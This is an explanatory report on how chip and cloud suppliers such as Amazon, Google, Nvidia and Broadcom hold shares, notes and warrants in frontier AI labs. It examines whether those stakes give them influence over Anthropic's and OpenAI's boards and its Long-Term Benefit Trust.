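# Supplier Ownership of Frontier AI Labs and Its Influence on Their Governance

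## Suppliers that own shares in AI labs

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Training and running these models takes an enormous amount of computing capacity (compute), and the labs get most of theirs from a few larger technology companies, several of which also own part of the labs they sell to. Anthropic, for example, rents chips from both Amazon and Google. When its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

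A supplier stake is a supplier's holding of shares in an AI lab, or of rights to obtain shares later. Supplier stakes matter for governance because suppliers can gain or lose money from a lab's decisions. For example, a lab that holds a model back for more safety testing may also rent less compute. A supplier that owns a tenth of the lab might try to talk it out of the delay, might have no way to do so, or might not mind. Which of these happens depends on votes and contracts that were mostly private until Anthropic published its listing papers in autumn 2026, with many of the prices and targets blacked out.

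### What a lab buys, and from whom

A lab needs chips that do many calculations at once, memory fast enough to keep those chips busy, and data centres with the power to run them. It rents most of this. Anthropic got most of its capacity in the first nine months of 2026 from a handful of cloud firms and other suppliers on long-term contracts, according to EconoTimes' summary of its filings, *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). That capacity ran on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic can move work between them as price and performance change, which makes it somewhat less dependent on any one seller.

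The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the closest to the labs in the supply chain. Next are the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which works with Google on TPUs. The designers rely heavily on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their chips, and on Micron, Samsung and SK hynix for the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Furthest from the labs is ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. ASML sells to chip and memory manufacturers and does not supply compute, so it could not cut off a lab's service, though a long delay in its deliveries would eventually affect every lab.

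Some companies operate at several points in this chain. Google designs chips, rents them to Anthropic, resells Claude to its own cloud customers and sells a rival model, Gemini. SpaceX owns the lab xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and also rents Anthropic GPU capacity in its Colossus data centres. Anthropic announced the rental agreement in a May 2026 funding release published by GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

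Much of the buying is done through compute commitments, contracts that require the lab to pay for a set amount of computing whether or not it uses it. Lichtenberg reports commitments by Anthropic of at least $121.3 billion to Google, running to 2033, and at least $110 billion to Amazon, running to 2036. Estimates of the total differ. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, apparently using a wider definition.

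### Why a supplier buys shares in its customer

One reason suppliers buy shares in AI labs is to secure orders. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in July 2026 to take up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD. As part of the deal, AMD pledged to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock. AMD was competing with Nvidia for that business, and the share purchase made its offer more attractive.

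A supplier may also finance its own sales, and Broadcom's deal with Anthropic is the clearest case. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion at 9% interest. Anthropic can use the loans only to pay the rent it owes Broadcom for chips, so no cash changes hands, but interest accumulates on the debt. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates the rent at about $125.2 billion over five years, so the loans could cover about a third of it. Share purchases can work similarly, though the link is looser. Amazon and Google have together invested roughly $51 billion in Anthropic, which must spend at least $231 billion with them.

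Lichtenberg estimates that at Anthropic's listing price of $83 a share, Amazon and Google had a paper gain of about $260 billion, more than three times what Anthropic raised from the public. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, interprets the stakes as hedges, since Google and Amazon would still profit from their shares if Claude beat Gemini or Amazon's Nova models.

Suppliers can also learn from a lab, though their shares may have little to do with it. Anthropic warns investors that cloud providers can see its pricing and may gain insight into its operations that could help their own competing products. They gain this knowledge by hosting and reselling Claude, so a cloud company that owned no shares would still have most of it.

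### Shares, votes and promises of shares

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally carries a claim on profits and a vote, but companies can also issue non-voting shares. All of Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are Class N stock, which carries a claim on profits but no vote on ordinary matters. Votes matter mainly because shareholders use them to elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. A company may also let an investor send a board observer, who attends meetings but cannot vote.

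Directors of an ordinary company work mainly for the shareholders' financial benefit. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors must balance this purpose against stockholders' returns and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, but they have wide discretion in how they do so.

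When a company issues new shares, existing holders are diluted, meaning each owns a smaller fraction of the company. In early 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, so investors in that round received 122/852, or about 14%, of the company. A holder who had 27% before the round and bought no new shares would own 27% × (1 − 0.14), or a little over 23%, afterward.

Suppliers often hold claims that can become shares, such as convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares on set terms. Amazon's notes from Anthropic have a face value of $6.2 billion and convert into about 1.84 billion shares, or $3.37 a share. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the claim was worth $152.8 billion at $83 a share. Some of the notes converted at the listing, but an ownership limit prevented the rest from converting.

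A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, often once the holder has met certain targets. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares, which OpenAI earns the right to buy in stages as it installs AMD's chips. Suppliers usually own shares in labs, but this deal would make OpenAI a part-owner of AMD if it bought the shares.

### From Microsoft's 2019 deal to Anthropic's listing

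Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI was a nonprofit that had just set up a subsidiary in which investors could earn a limited return, and the same deal made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and commercial partner.

*Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023 and put in around $8 billion over several instalments. Google also bought a stake. In September 2025, ASML led a funding round at Mistral, a French lab, with €1.3 billion. The following month, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI and Microsoft jointly valued Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion. Late that year, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion.

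The investments then became much larger. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on 27 February, announced $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. OpenAI's entire October 2024 round raised $6.6 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). Amazon now had stakes in both leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. In April Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion. Micron, Samsung and SK hynix joined Anthropic's May round, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a secondary reconstruction and the weakest source for any of these holdings.

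Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially to go public within about a week of each other in June (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). Anthropic published its filing on 26 October and priced its shares on 18 November. Seven companies in its supply chain bought $26 billion of its non-voting stock alongside the public offering, at the same price.

### Money paid and money promised

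Announcements tend to lead with the most a supplier might invest, even when part of it is milestone financing, which the investor releases only when the lab meets stated targets. Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon's "$50 billion" for OpenAI began with $15 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that the other $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technical milestone. Google's $40 billion for Anthropic consisted of $10 billion upfront and $30 billion subject to conditions. Rijo found that Google can tie those conditions to Anthropic's revenue.

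The same money is also easy to count twice. Google's $10 billion purchase at the listing partly met its earlier promise, so adding it to the $40 billion overstates the total. Nvidia's $10 billion purchase appears to have been made under its 2025 pledge, but Cape Fear Advisors, which makes that link, calls it its own inference. Amazon had promised Anthropic up to $33 billion in all and had paid about $18 billion by the listing, leaving up to about $15 billion still to be paid.

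The companies have disclosed less about the other labs. Microsoft reported in its filing for the quarter to September 2025 that it had paid $11.6 billion of the $13 billion it had promised OpenAI. Converge Digest noted that Microsoft also joined OpenAI's 2026 round, for an amount that neither company reported separately. xAI named Nvidia as a strategic investor in January 2026 without giving the size of Nvidia's investment, and SpaceX bought xAI a month later with its own shares. Nvidia also joined the Mistral round that ASML led.

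| Supplier | Lab | What it sells | Paid or firmly committed | Promised on conditions | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | Trainium chips, cloud capacity | about $18bn | up to about $15bn | 2023–2026 | Lichtenberg; Nolan |
| Google | Anthropic | TPUs, cloud capacity | about $33bn | what remains of $30bn | 2023–2026 | Lichtenberg; Nolan |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | GPUs | $10bn at listing | none known beyond the 2025 pledge | Nov 2026 | Cape Fear Advisors |
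| AMD | Anthropic | GPUs | $2.5bn | up to $2.5bn | Nov 2026 | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Broadcom | Anthropic | leased chips | $1bn | $42bn, as loans for rent | Nov 2026 | Cape Fear Advisors; Rijo |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | cloud capacity | $1bn at listing | up to $5bn pledged in 2025 | Nov 2026 | Cape Fear Advisors; Nolan |
| Micron | Anthropic | memory, mostly through chipmakers | $1bn at listing | none known | May and Nov 2026 | Cape Fear Advisors; Augment |
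| Samsung, SK hynix | Anthropic | memory, mostly through chipmakers | undisclosed | none known | May 2026 | Augment |
| TSMC | Anthropic | chip manufacture, through designers | $0.5bn | none known | Nov 2026 | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | cloud capacity | $11.6bn by Sept 2025, plus an undisclosed sum in 2026 | $1.4bn outstanding in Sept 2025 | 2019–2026 | Microsoft's quarterly filing |
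| Amazon | OpenAI | cloud capacity | $15bn | $35bn | Feb–Mar 2026 | Tom's Hardware; Bloomberg |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | GPUs | $30bn | none known | Feb–Mar 2026 | Bloomberg |
| Nvidia | xAI (now in SpaceX) | GPUs | undisclosed | none known | Jan 2026 | xAI's announcement |
| ASML | Mistral | nothing directly; equipment for chipmakers | €1.3bn | none known | Sept 2025 | ASML's announcement |
| Nvidia | Mistral | GPUs | undisclosed | none known | Sept 2025 | Mistral's announcement |

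Nvidia owns shares in all four labs, so its shares alone seem unlikely to lead it to use any influence it has to favour one lab's safety policy over another's.

### Three answers to the question of influence

Some observers think these stakes give suppliers effective control of the labs. Siegler argues that the big technology companies already literally own the labs, and avoid formal control only because it would draw scrutiny. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these deals as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, speaks more cautiously of "the deep kind of conflicts."

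The opposite view is that the stakes are passive investments. Amazon and Google cannot vote their Anthropic shares, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run it more or less indefinitely. A supplier in that position can sell or hold its shares, like any other investor with a large portfolio.

Others hold that labs and suppliers depend on each other, and that the shares matter little by comparison. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) gives an estimate for the AI business alone. A supplier with that much at stake has reason to be careful with its customer. But some suppliers depend on a lab far more than others do. In *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the yearly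 value of Anthropic's contract equals 63% of revenue at SpaceX and 39% at Broadcom, but only 4.1% at Alphabet, Google's parent, and 1.5% at Amazon. Alphabet and Amazon, Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders, are therefore among the suppliers that could most easily do without its business.

An assessment of a supplier's influence over a particular lab can start with the supplier's shares and votes, including shares it could still obtain through notes and warrants. The next step is to find out who elects and removes the directors, since a large shareholder may have no say in this. The supply contracts then show what the supplier can withhold and on what grounds. A supplier that can press a lab may not want to, so it helps to work out what it would gain or lose if the lab slowed down, and to compare that with what happened when Microsoft fell out with OpenAI and when Amazon's interests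 conflicted with Anthropic's. The lab's safety commitments need a separate check, to see whether any gave way where a supplier had a reason to object. Competition law has its own tests of influence, and a stake well short of a majority can meet some of them. Safeguards are easiest to assess last, once the route of influence is clear, because removing a supplier's votes does not affect a contract that lets it withhold chips.

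## Counting a supplier's shares and votes

A headline figure such as Amazon's 14.6% of Anthropic is Amazon's fraction of the shares that existed on a particular day. It leaves out shares that Amazon can still obtain and does not measure voting power. Calculating a supplier's economic interest and voting power starts with establishing which shares the percentage counts. The next steps are to add the shares that the supplier's notes and warrants could become, apply any contractual limit on its holding, and count its votes by share class.

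### Outstanding and fully diluted shares

A company's outstanding shares are the ones it has already issued. Its fully diluted count adds shares it may have to issue later, for example to employees with options or lenders with convertible notes.

The difference explains why reports of Anthropic's listing imply two different valuations. Amazon held 1.94 billion shares at the listing, which Lichtenberg reported as 14.6% of the company. That implies a total of about 13.3 billion shares, worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 each. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, gave a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the same price.

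Anthropic's IPO valuation was $1.10 trillion or $1.51 trillion, depending on which shares are counted. The lower figure covers the 13.22 billion outstanding shares that Cape Fear Advisors found in Anthropic's final prospectus, the version of the listing document that contains the actual price. The higher figure covers 18.14 billion shares, because it adds every further share that Anthropic's plans and contracts could produce, which the prospectus also lists. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), citing Axios, likewise describes the $1.5 trillion as a fully diluted valuation.

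Amazon's unconverted notes account for 1.55 billion of the 4.92 billion shares in the gap. The rest would go mostly to employees, through options and through stock units that they earn over time. Anthropic counts options by the treasury method, which assumes that the company uses the money from option holders to buy back its own shares. For example, an option to buy 100 shares at $20 each would bring in $2,000, enough to buy back 24 shares at $83, so the option adds 76 shares to the count.

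A week before the listing, Sorace's *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation* (2026) reported a valuation of up to $1.02 trillion, while ABC News' *Anthropic seeks valuation of about $1.3 trillion* (2026) reported about $1.3 trillion from the same filing. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* traced the gap to the same two ways of counting.

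| Anthropic shares counted | Total | Value at $83 | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding, final prospectus | 13.22bn | $1.10tn | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Outstanding, after the underwriters' extra shares | 13.37bn | $1.11tn | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| Outstanding in the prospectus, plus all of Amazon's notes | 14.77bn | $1.23tn | 23.6% | 12.0% |
| Fully diluted | 18.14bn | $1.51tn | 19.2% | 9.8% |

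The outstanding share count gives a supplier's present share of dividends and, if its stock has voting rights, of votes. The fully diluted count is better for estimating what ownership might be once everyone has received the shares the company owes them. That calculation must include the supplier's own notes in both its holding and the total. Dividing Amazon's current 1.94 billion shares by the fully diluted total of 18.14 billion gives 10.7%, which is too low because only the total includes Amazon's notes.

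### Amazon's notes and the 12% cap

Amazon's notes convert into a fixed number of shares because their conversion prices were set at the time of Amazon's early investments. Each $1 increase in Anthropic's share price therefore adds about $1.84 billion to the value of Amazon's claim. Fortune (2026) described the terms as undisclosed in June. By November, Anthropic had published more, and Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reported conversion prices of about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan.

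According to Cape Fear Advisors, notes for 293 million shares converted at the listing. The notes for the other 1.55 billion became "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter as far as an ownership cap permits. Anthropic repays in cash whatever is left when the notes fall due. Full conversion would bring Amazon to 3.48 billion shares. Since these would be new shares, Anthropic's total would also rise, from 13.22 billion to 14.77 billion, and Amazon would hold 23.6%. Dividing by the old total would incorrectly give 26.4%.

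Amazon owns 14.6% of the outstanding shares despite a 12% cap, probably because the contract measures the cap against a larger share count. If Amazon converted as many notes as the cap allowed, its 1.94 billion shares were 12% of about 16.1 billion, which lies between the outstanding and fully diluted totals. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic, but it suggests that the 12% and 14.6% figures are not directly comparable.

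The cap also restrains Amazon less than it appears to. Amazon seems to have been able to waive it, since Lichtenberg reports that it chose not to do so for the listing. The cap limits how much Amazon owns at any one time, not how much it can obtain in total, so if Amazon sold 100 million shares, it could convert notes into roughly as many new ones. Amazon keeps the notes it hasn't converted, which were worth about $128 billion at the listing price. The 23.6% figure is therefore a better guide to Amazon's economic interest than 14.6%.

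Fortune reported from court documents that Google's contract also caps its holding at 15%. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the purchase agreement for the listing allowed for this cap. If the purchase had taken Google over a contractual threshold, it would have received fewer shares and a note for the remainder. Google received all its shares and ended with 1.77 billion. Zinner (2026) calculates in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google's financing agreement still has $10 billion left, subject to conditions. At $83 a share, that money would take Google to about 14.1% of the outstanding shares, still under 15%.

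### The $26 billion sale beside the listing

The seven suppliers that bought stock alongside the listing received 313,253,007 Class N shares in total, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. Each had agreed to spend a fixed dollar amount, so a higher share price meant fewer shares.

Google and Nvidia each received 120.5 million shares for $10 billion, and AMD received 30.1 million for $2.5 billion. Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft each received 12 million for $1 billion, and TSMC Partners, part of the TSMC group, received 6 million for $500 million. If Anthropic had priced the listing at $74 a share, the middle of its planned range, their combined $26 billion would have bought 351 million shares.

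The seven purchases together come to about 2.4% of Anthropic. Nvidia's is 0.9% and Broadcom's is less than 0.1%. Any influence Broadcom has over Anthropic comes from its being the owner of leased chips and a lender, because its purchase at the listing would be too small to matter even if the shares could vote.

Dollars invested are also a poor guide to ownership because suppliers bought at very different prices. Amazon has paid in about $18 billion and has shares and notes that amount to 3.48 billion shares, while Google has paid about $33 billion for 1.77 billion. Even as late as April, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026), Amazon invested $5 billion at a valuation of $350 billion before the new money, although other investors had by then offered to invest at more than $800 billion. Amazon's $5 billion bought about 1.4% of Anthropic, compared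 with the 0.6% it would have bought at $800 billion.

### When Class N stock votes

According to Anthropic's listing papers, Class N shares have the same rights as the publicly traded Class A shares except on voting and conversion. Each Class A share has one vote, while Class N shares have none "except as otherwise required by law". Amazon and Google therefore have no say in electing directors. Class A holders also have limited power, because a single share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the general vote and a separate trust elects most of the board.

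Class N stock generally becomes Class A when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. An outsider who bought Amazon's shares would therefore get votes, but Amazon could not gain votes by moving the shares into a subsidiary. Amazon, Google and the other buyers in the November sale hold about 3.9 billion Class N shares, which leaves at most 9.5 billion Class A. Someone who bought Amazon's entire holding would own about 17% of Class A after the conversion. All Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote, so the buyer would have about 8.5% of it. A gradual sale on the Nasdaq would spread those votes among many investors.

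Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the corporation statute requires some votes even for stock that a company's charter calls non-voting. Holders of a class of stock vote separately on a charter amendment that would worsen the class's special rights, change its par value, or change the number of shares the company may issue in that class, though a charter can remove the vote on the number of shares.

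Delaware's courts read this protection narrowly. When Snap and Fox amended their charters to shield officers from some lawsuits, holders of non-voting stock argued that they should have had a separate vote because the change weakened their ability to sue. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2024, holding that the statute protects rights particular to a class and that the right to sue belongs to shareholders generally. Taking away Class N's right to convert on sale would probably trigger a class vote, but delaying a model would not.

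Amazon and Google would dominate any class vote that did happen. Of the 3.9 billion Class N shares counted above, Amazon holds just under half and Google about 45%. An amendment needs a majority of the class, so it could pass over Amazon's objection only if almost every other holder supported it. If all of Amazon's notes converted, Amazon would have about 64% of the class and could block an amendment alone. Other suppliers may hold some Class N shares from earlier rounds, which would lower these percentages a little. The class vote gives Amazon strong protection, but only for the terms on which it owns its shares.

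### OpenAI, Mistral and the AMD warrant

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was roughly 27% in October 2025, on a diluted basis that counted the holdings of employees, investors and the OpenAI Foundation, the group's nonprofit. The closest equivalent for Anthropic is the 19.2% figure for Amazon's stake, not the 14.6% figure.

If OpenAI issued stock for the whole $122 billion of its early 2026 round, Microsoft's share fell to a little over 23%. But that total appears to include Amazon's conditional $35 billion. Without that money, the round would be $87 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, so new investors would have received 10.6% instead of 14.3%, and Microsoft would have kept about 24%. Microsoft also bought an undisclosed amount of stock in the round, and each $1 billion would add roughly 0.12 of a percentage point to its share. A reasonable estimate after the round is therefore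 23% to 24%, plus whatever that purchase added, minus any dilution from stock OpenAI has since issued to others.

ASML reported that its September 2025 stake in Mistral was about 11%, also on a fully diluted basis. This is consistent with its investment of €1.3 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. Any later issue of shares would have reduced that percentage unless ASML bought more.

OpenAI could become a part-owner of AMD through a warrant to buy shares at one cent each. It earns the first batch of shares when it deploys its first gigawatt of AMD chips, and the rest as its purchases grow towards six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach set levels, rising to $600 for the last batch.

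OpenAI's warrant for 160 million AMD shares would give it about 8.9% of the company if exercised in full. News reports often described it as 10%, which is close to its 9.8% share of the roughly 1.63 billion shares AMD had outstanding at the time. But AMD would issue new shares to OpenAI, bringing the total to about 1.79 billion. The warrant gives OpenAI no votes until it earns a batch of shares and buys them. Those shares would be ordinary voting stock, unlike Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic.

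### Common errors

Mixing preliminary and final figures is a minor mistake. The preliminary figures of 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google assumed a price of $74 a share. Google's final figure fell to 13.4% because its $10 billion bought 120 million shares instead of 135 million, and because Anthropic raised the public offering from 825 million shares to 980 million. The underwriters, the banks selling the shares, then used an option to buy another 147 million, which lowered both stakes by about a tenth of a point. Multiplying a percentage based on one share count by a valuation based on another causes a much larger error. For example, 14.6% of $1.5 trillion is $219 billion, but Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion.

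Another mistake is to count promised money as invested before the supplier pays it and receives shares, or to count it again when the payment comes. Zinner points out that $12.5 billion of the $26 billion sale came from Google and AMD under earlier commitments. If Nvidia's $10 billion and Microsoft's $1 billion also came under their 2025 pledges, only $2.5 billion, from Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners, had not been promised before.

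Shares without votes still carry other rights. The buyers in the November sale did not sign a lock-up (an agreement not to sell for a set period), although US securities law restricts how soon they can resell unregistered shares to the public. Delaware law lets any stockholder with a proper purpose inspect certain company records. It also lets stockholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over how the directors balance profit against the public purpose, if they own at least 2% of the company or $2 million of its stock, whichever is less. All seven buyers and Amazon easily qualify, whether or not their shares carry votes. A supplier that thought Anthropic was giving its shareholders too little weight could therefore sue, but the suit would be hard to win because the statute protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve.

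## Who chooses a lab's board

No supplier appoints a director at Anthropic or OpenAI, however many shares it owns. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic chooses four of its seven directors, and the company's founders choose the other three. Amazon and Google cannot vote for these directors, though they can sue them. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation chooses the whole board.

That removes a shareholder's most direct way of influencing a company. Suppliers could still have influence in other ways, because somebody may be able to change the rules, and a director whom no supplier appointed may still have reasons to keep a supplier happy.

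### What to ask about any board

Five questions cover most of what matters:

- Who elects each director, and who can remove one? These may be different people. A shareholder who can remove directors but not replace them can disrupt a board without controlling it.
- Who can change those rules? In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are incorporated, the board has to propose a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it.
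- Which decisions need an investor's consent? An investor with no seat may still have a veto over new share issues or a sale of the company.
- Who attends as an observer? An observer usually sees the same papers as the directors and can speak.
- What must the directors weigh, and who can take them to court if they don't?

A company's charter normally shows who elects the directors. Consent rights and board observer seats are more often set out in separate investor agreements, which private companies rarely publish.

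### Anthropic's seven seats

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them. Two classes consist of a single share each (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
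| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

Stockholders elect the other three directors in the general vote, so the founders can fill those seats with their Class F share alone. A majority of the seven founders (four people) decides how the share votes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). If no majority forms, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

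The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, which would raise their combined vote further above half if all seven voted together. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but this would barely weaken their control, since Class F keeps its 50.1% of the vote however few other shares they own. They may also keep the votes on some donated shares. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the S-1's exhibits that let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, vote shares belonging to charities.

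Investors had more say before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that as of early October, holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that companies sell to early investors, had elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. If Anthropic issued certain kinds of stock without Razavi's approval, other investors' protections against dilution took effect. An earlier charter went further, requiring either Razavi's approval or the votes of 61% of directors for decisions on a list that Anthropic kept secret.

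In September, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' share, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Under the new structure, holders of the founders' share and Class A stock elect Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, and a third director whom the company had not yet named in late September. No outside investor has its own seat any more.

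None of the directors whom loops listed came from a supplier. Court documents made public in 2025 showed that Google's contract with Anthropic gave it neither a board seat nor a board observer. The investors' rights agreement that Anthropic filed with its S-1 is the first place to check whether another supplier has an observer.

The founders lose their share of the vote once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect the three ordinary directors alone. This would make Amazon's shares more valuable to an outside buyer who wanted influence, because they would give the buyer about 17% of the vote in those elections instead of about 8.5%.

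KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes Anthropic's plan for this, a rule that would then divide the board into three groups of similar size with three-year terms. If each group had one of the three ordinary seats, a hostile investor would need three annual elections to win them all, and would still face four directors the trust had chosen.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

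Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by a Yale professor and Anthropic's outside lawyers, explained that the trust would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. The last step was due on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The board has since grown to seven directors.

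The trust has five trustee seats. According to Zinner, existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, renewable without limit. They must notify the board's nominating and governance committee in advance but do not need its consent, and the procedure does not let shareholders or suppliers pick trustees. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects its members to be independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of its board.

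The trust acts mainly by choosing directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body that is insulated from financial interest in the company and does not make day-to-day decisions. The charter that loops examined also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or the sale of most of the company's shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. But loops found no such veto in the charter and presumed that the trust would respond to a notice by acting through its directors.

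The trust could lose its majority because, as Zinner notes, one of its four seats needs an additional approval. If that approval were withheld, the trust could freely fill only three seats, the same number as the founders.

### Is the trust weaker than it looks?

Critics have argued since 2023 that shareholders could overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the size of the majority required. Amazon and Google were becoming large shareholders, so they might have supplied much of it.

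The 2026 documents support half of this. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the trust if they act together with the employees. The trust's power therefore depends on founders and employees, but not on suppliers, whose Class N stock has no vote on the matter. Employees probably vote through Class E stock, and Rijo found that holders lose that stock if they go to work for a competitor.

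The override does not seem to come from the charter. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, another LessWrong post, found that stockholders could not strip the Class T stock of its powers without the trust's consent. loops reached the same result for the September 2026 charter, which required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes to turn Class T into ordinary stock. loops inferred that any override had to be in the trust agreement. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a machine-made compilation useful only as a lead, one of two override routes before November 2025 required 75% of voting power, excluding non-voting preferred stock. If that is right, Amazon and Google could not have used that route in 2023 either.

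The trust's designers wrote in 2023 that groups of stockholders could enforce the trust if they had held enough of the company's equity for long enough. Enforcing a trust ordinarily means asking a court to hold the trustees to its terms, so this wouldn't let a stockholder replace them or dictate their choices. The threshold was based on equity rather than votes, and Amazon has been a large shareholder since 2023. If the current agreement keeps that wording, Amazon could be one of the few stockholders able to take the trustees to court.

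The complaint that the trust's terms were secret was fair until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its S-1. Bilanz had described the terms as undisclosed on 22 October, two weeks after loops asked Anthropic to publish them. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts in the same filing, so the public now knows more about who governs the company than about what it owes its suppliers.

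The trust's record gives critics their best argument. Two of its five original trustees left in December 2023 and April 2024, according to a later comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, and Anthropic said only that the trustees would elect replacements in due course. At that point, stockholders had chosen three of the four directors. After Anthropic had raised more than $6 billion, a reader of its charter concluded that the trust was probably already entitled to choose a majority of the board. The trust's appointees became a majority only in 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined the board.

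The trust lost that majority when Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May. loops found the seat still empty on 7 October. For more than four months, the trust's appointees held three of six occupied seats, and the charter let the chief executive break ties. Nobody has suggested that a supplier caused the delay. loops thought Kreps had probably left over a conflict of interest, and it may simply be hard to find a qualified director without one. Still, the trust let this safeguard lapse while Anthropic was preparing its listing and designing the founders' share.

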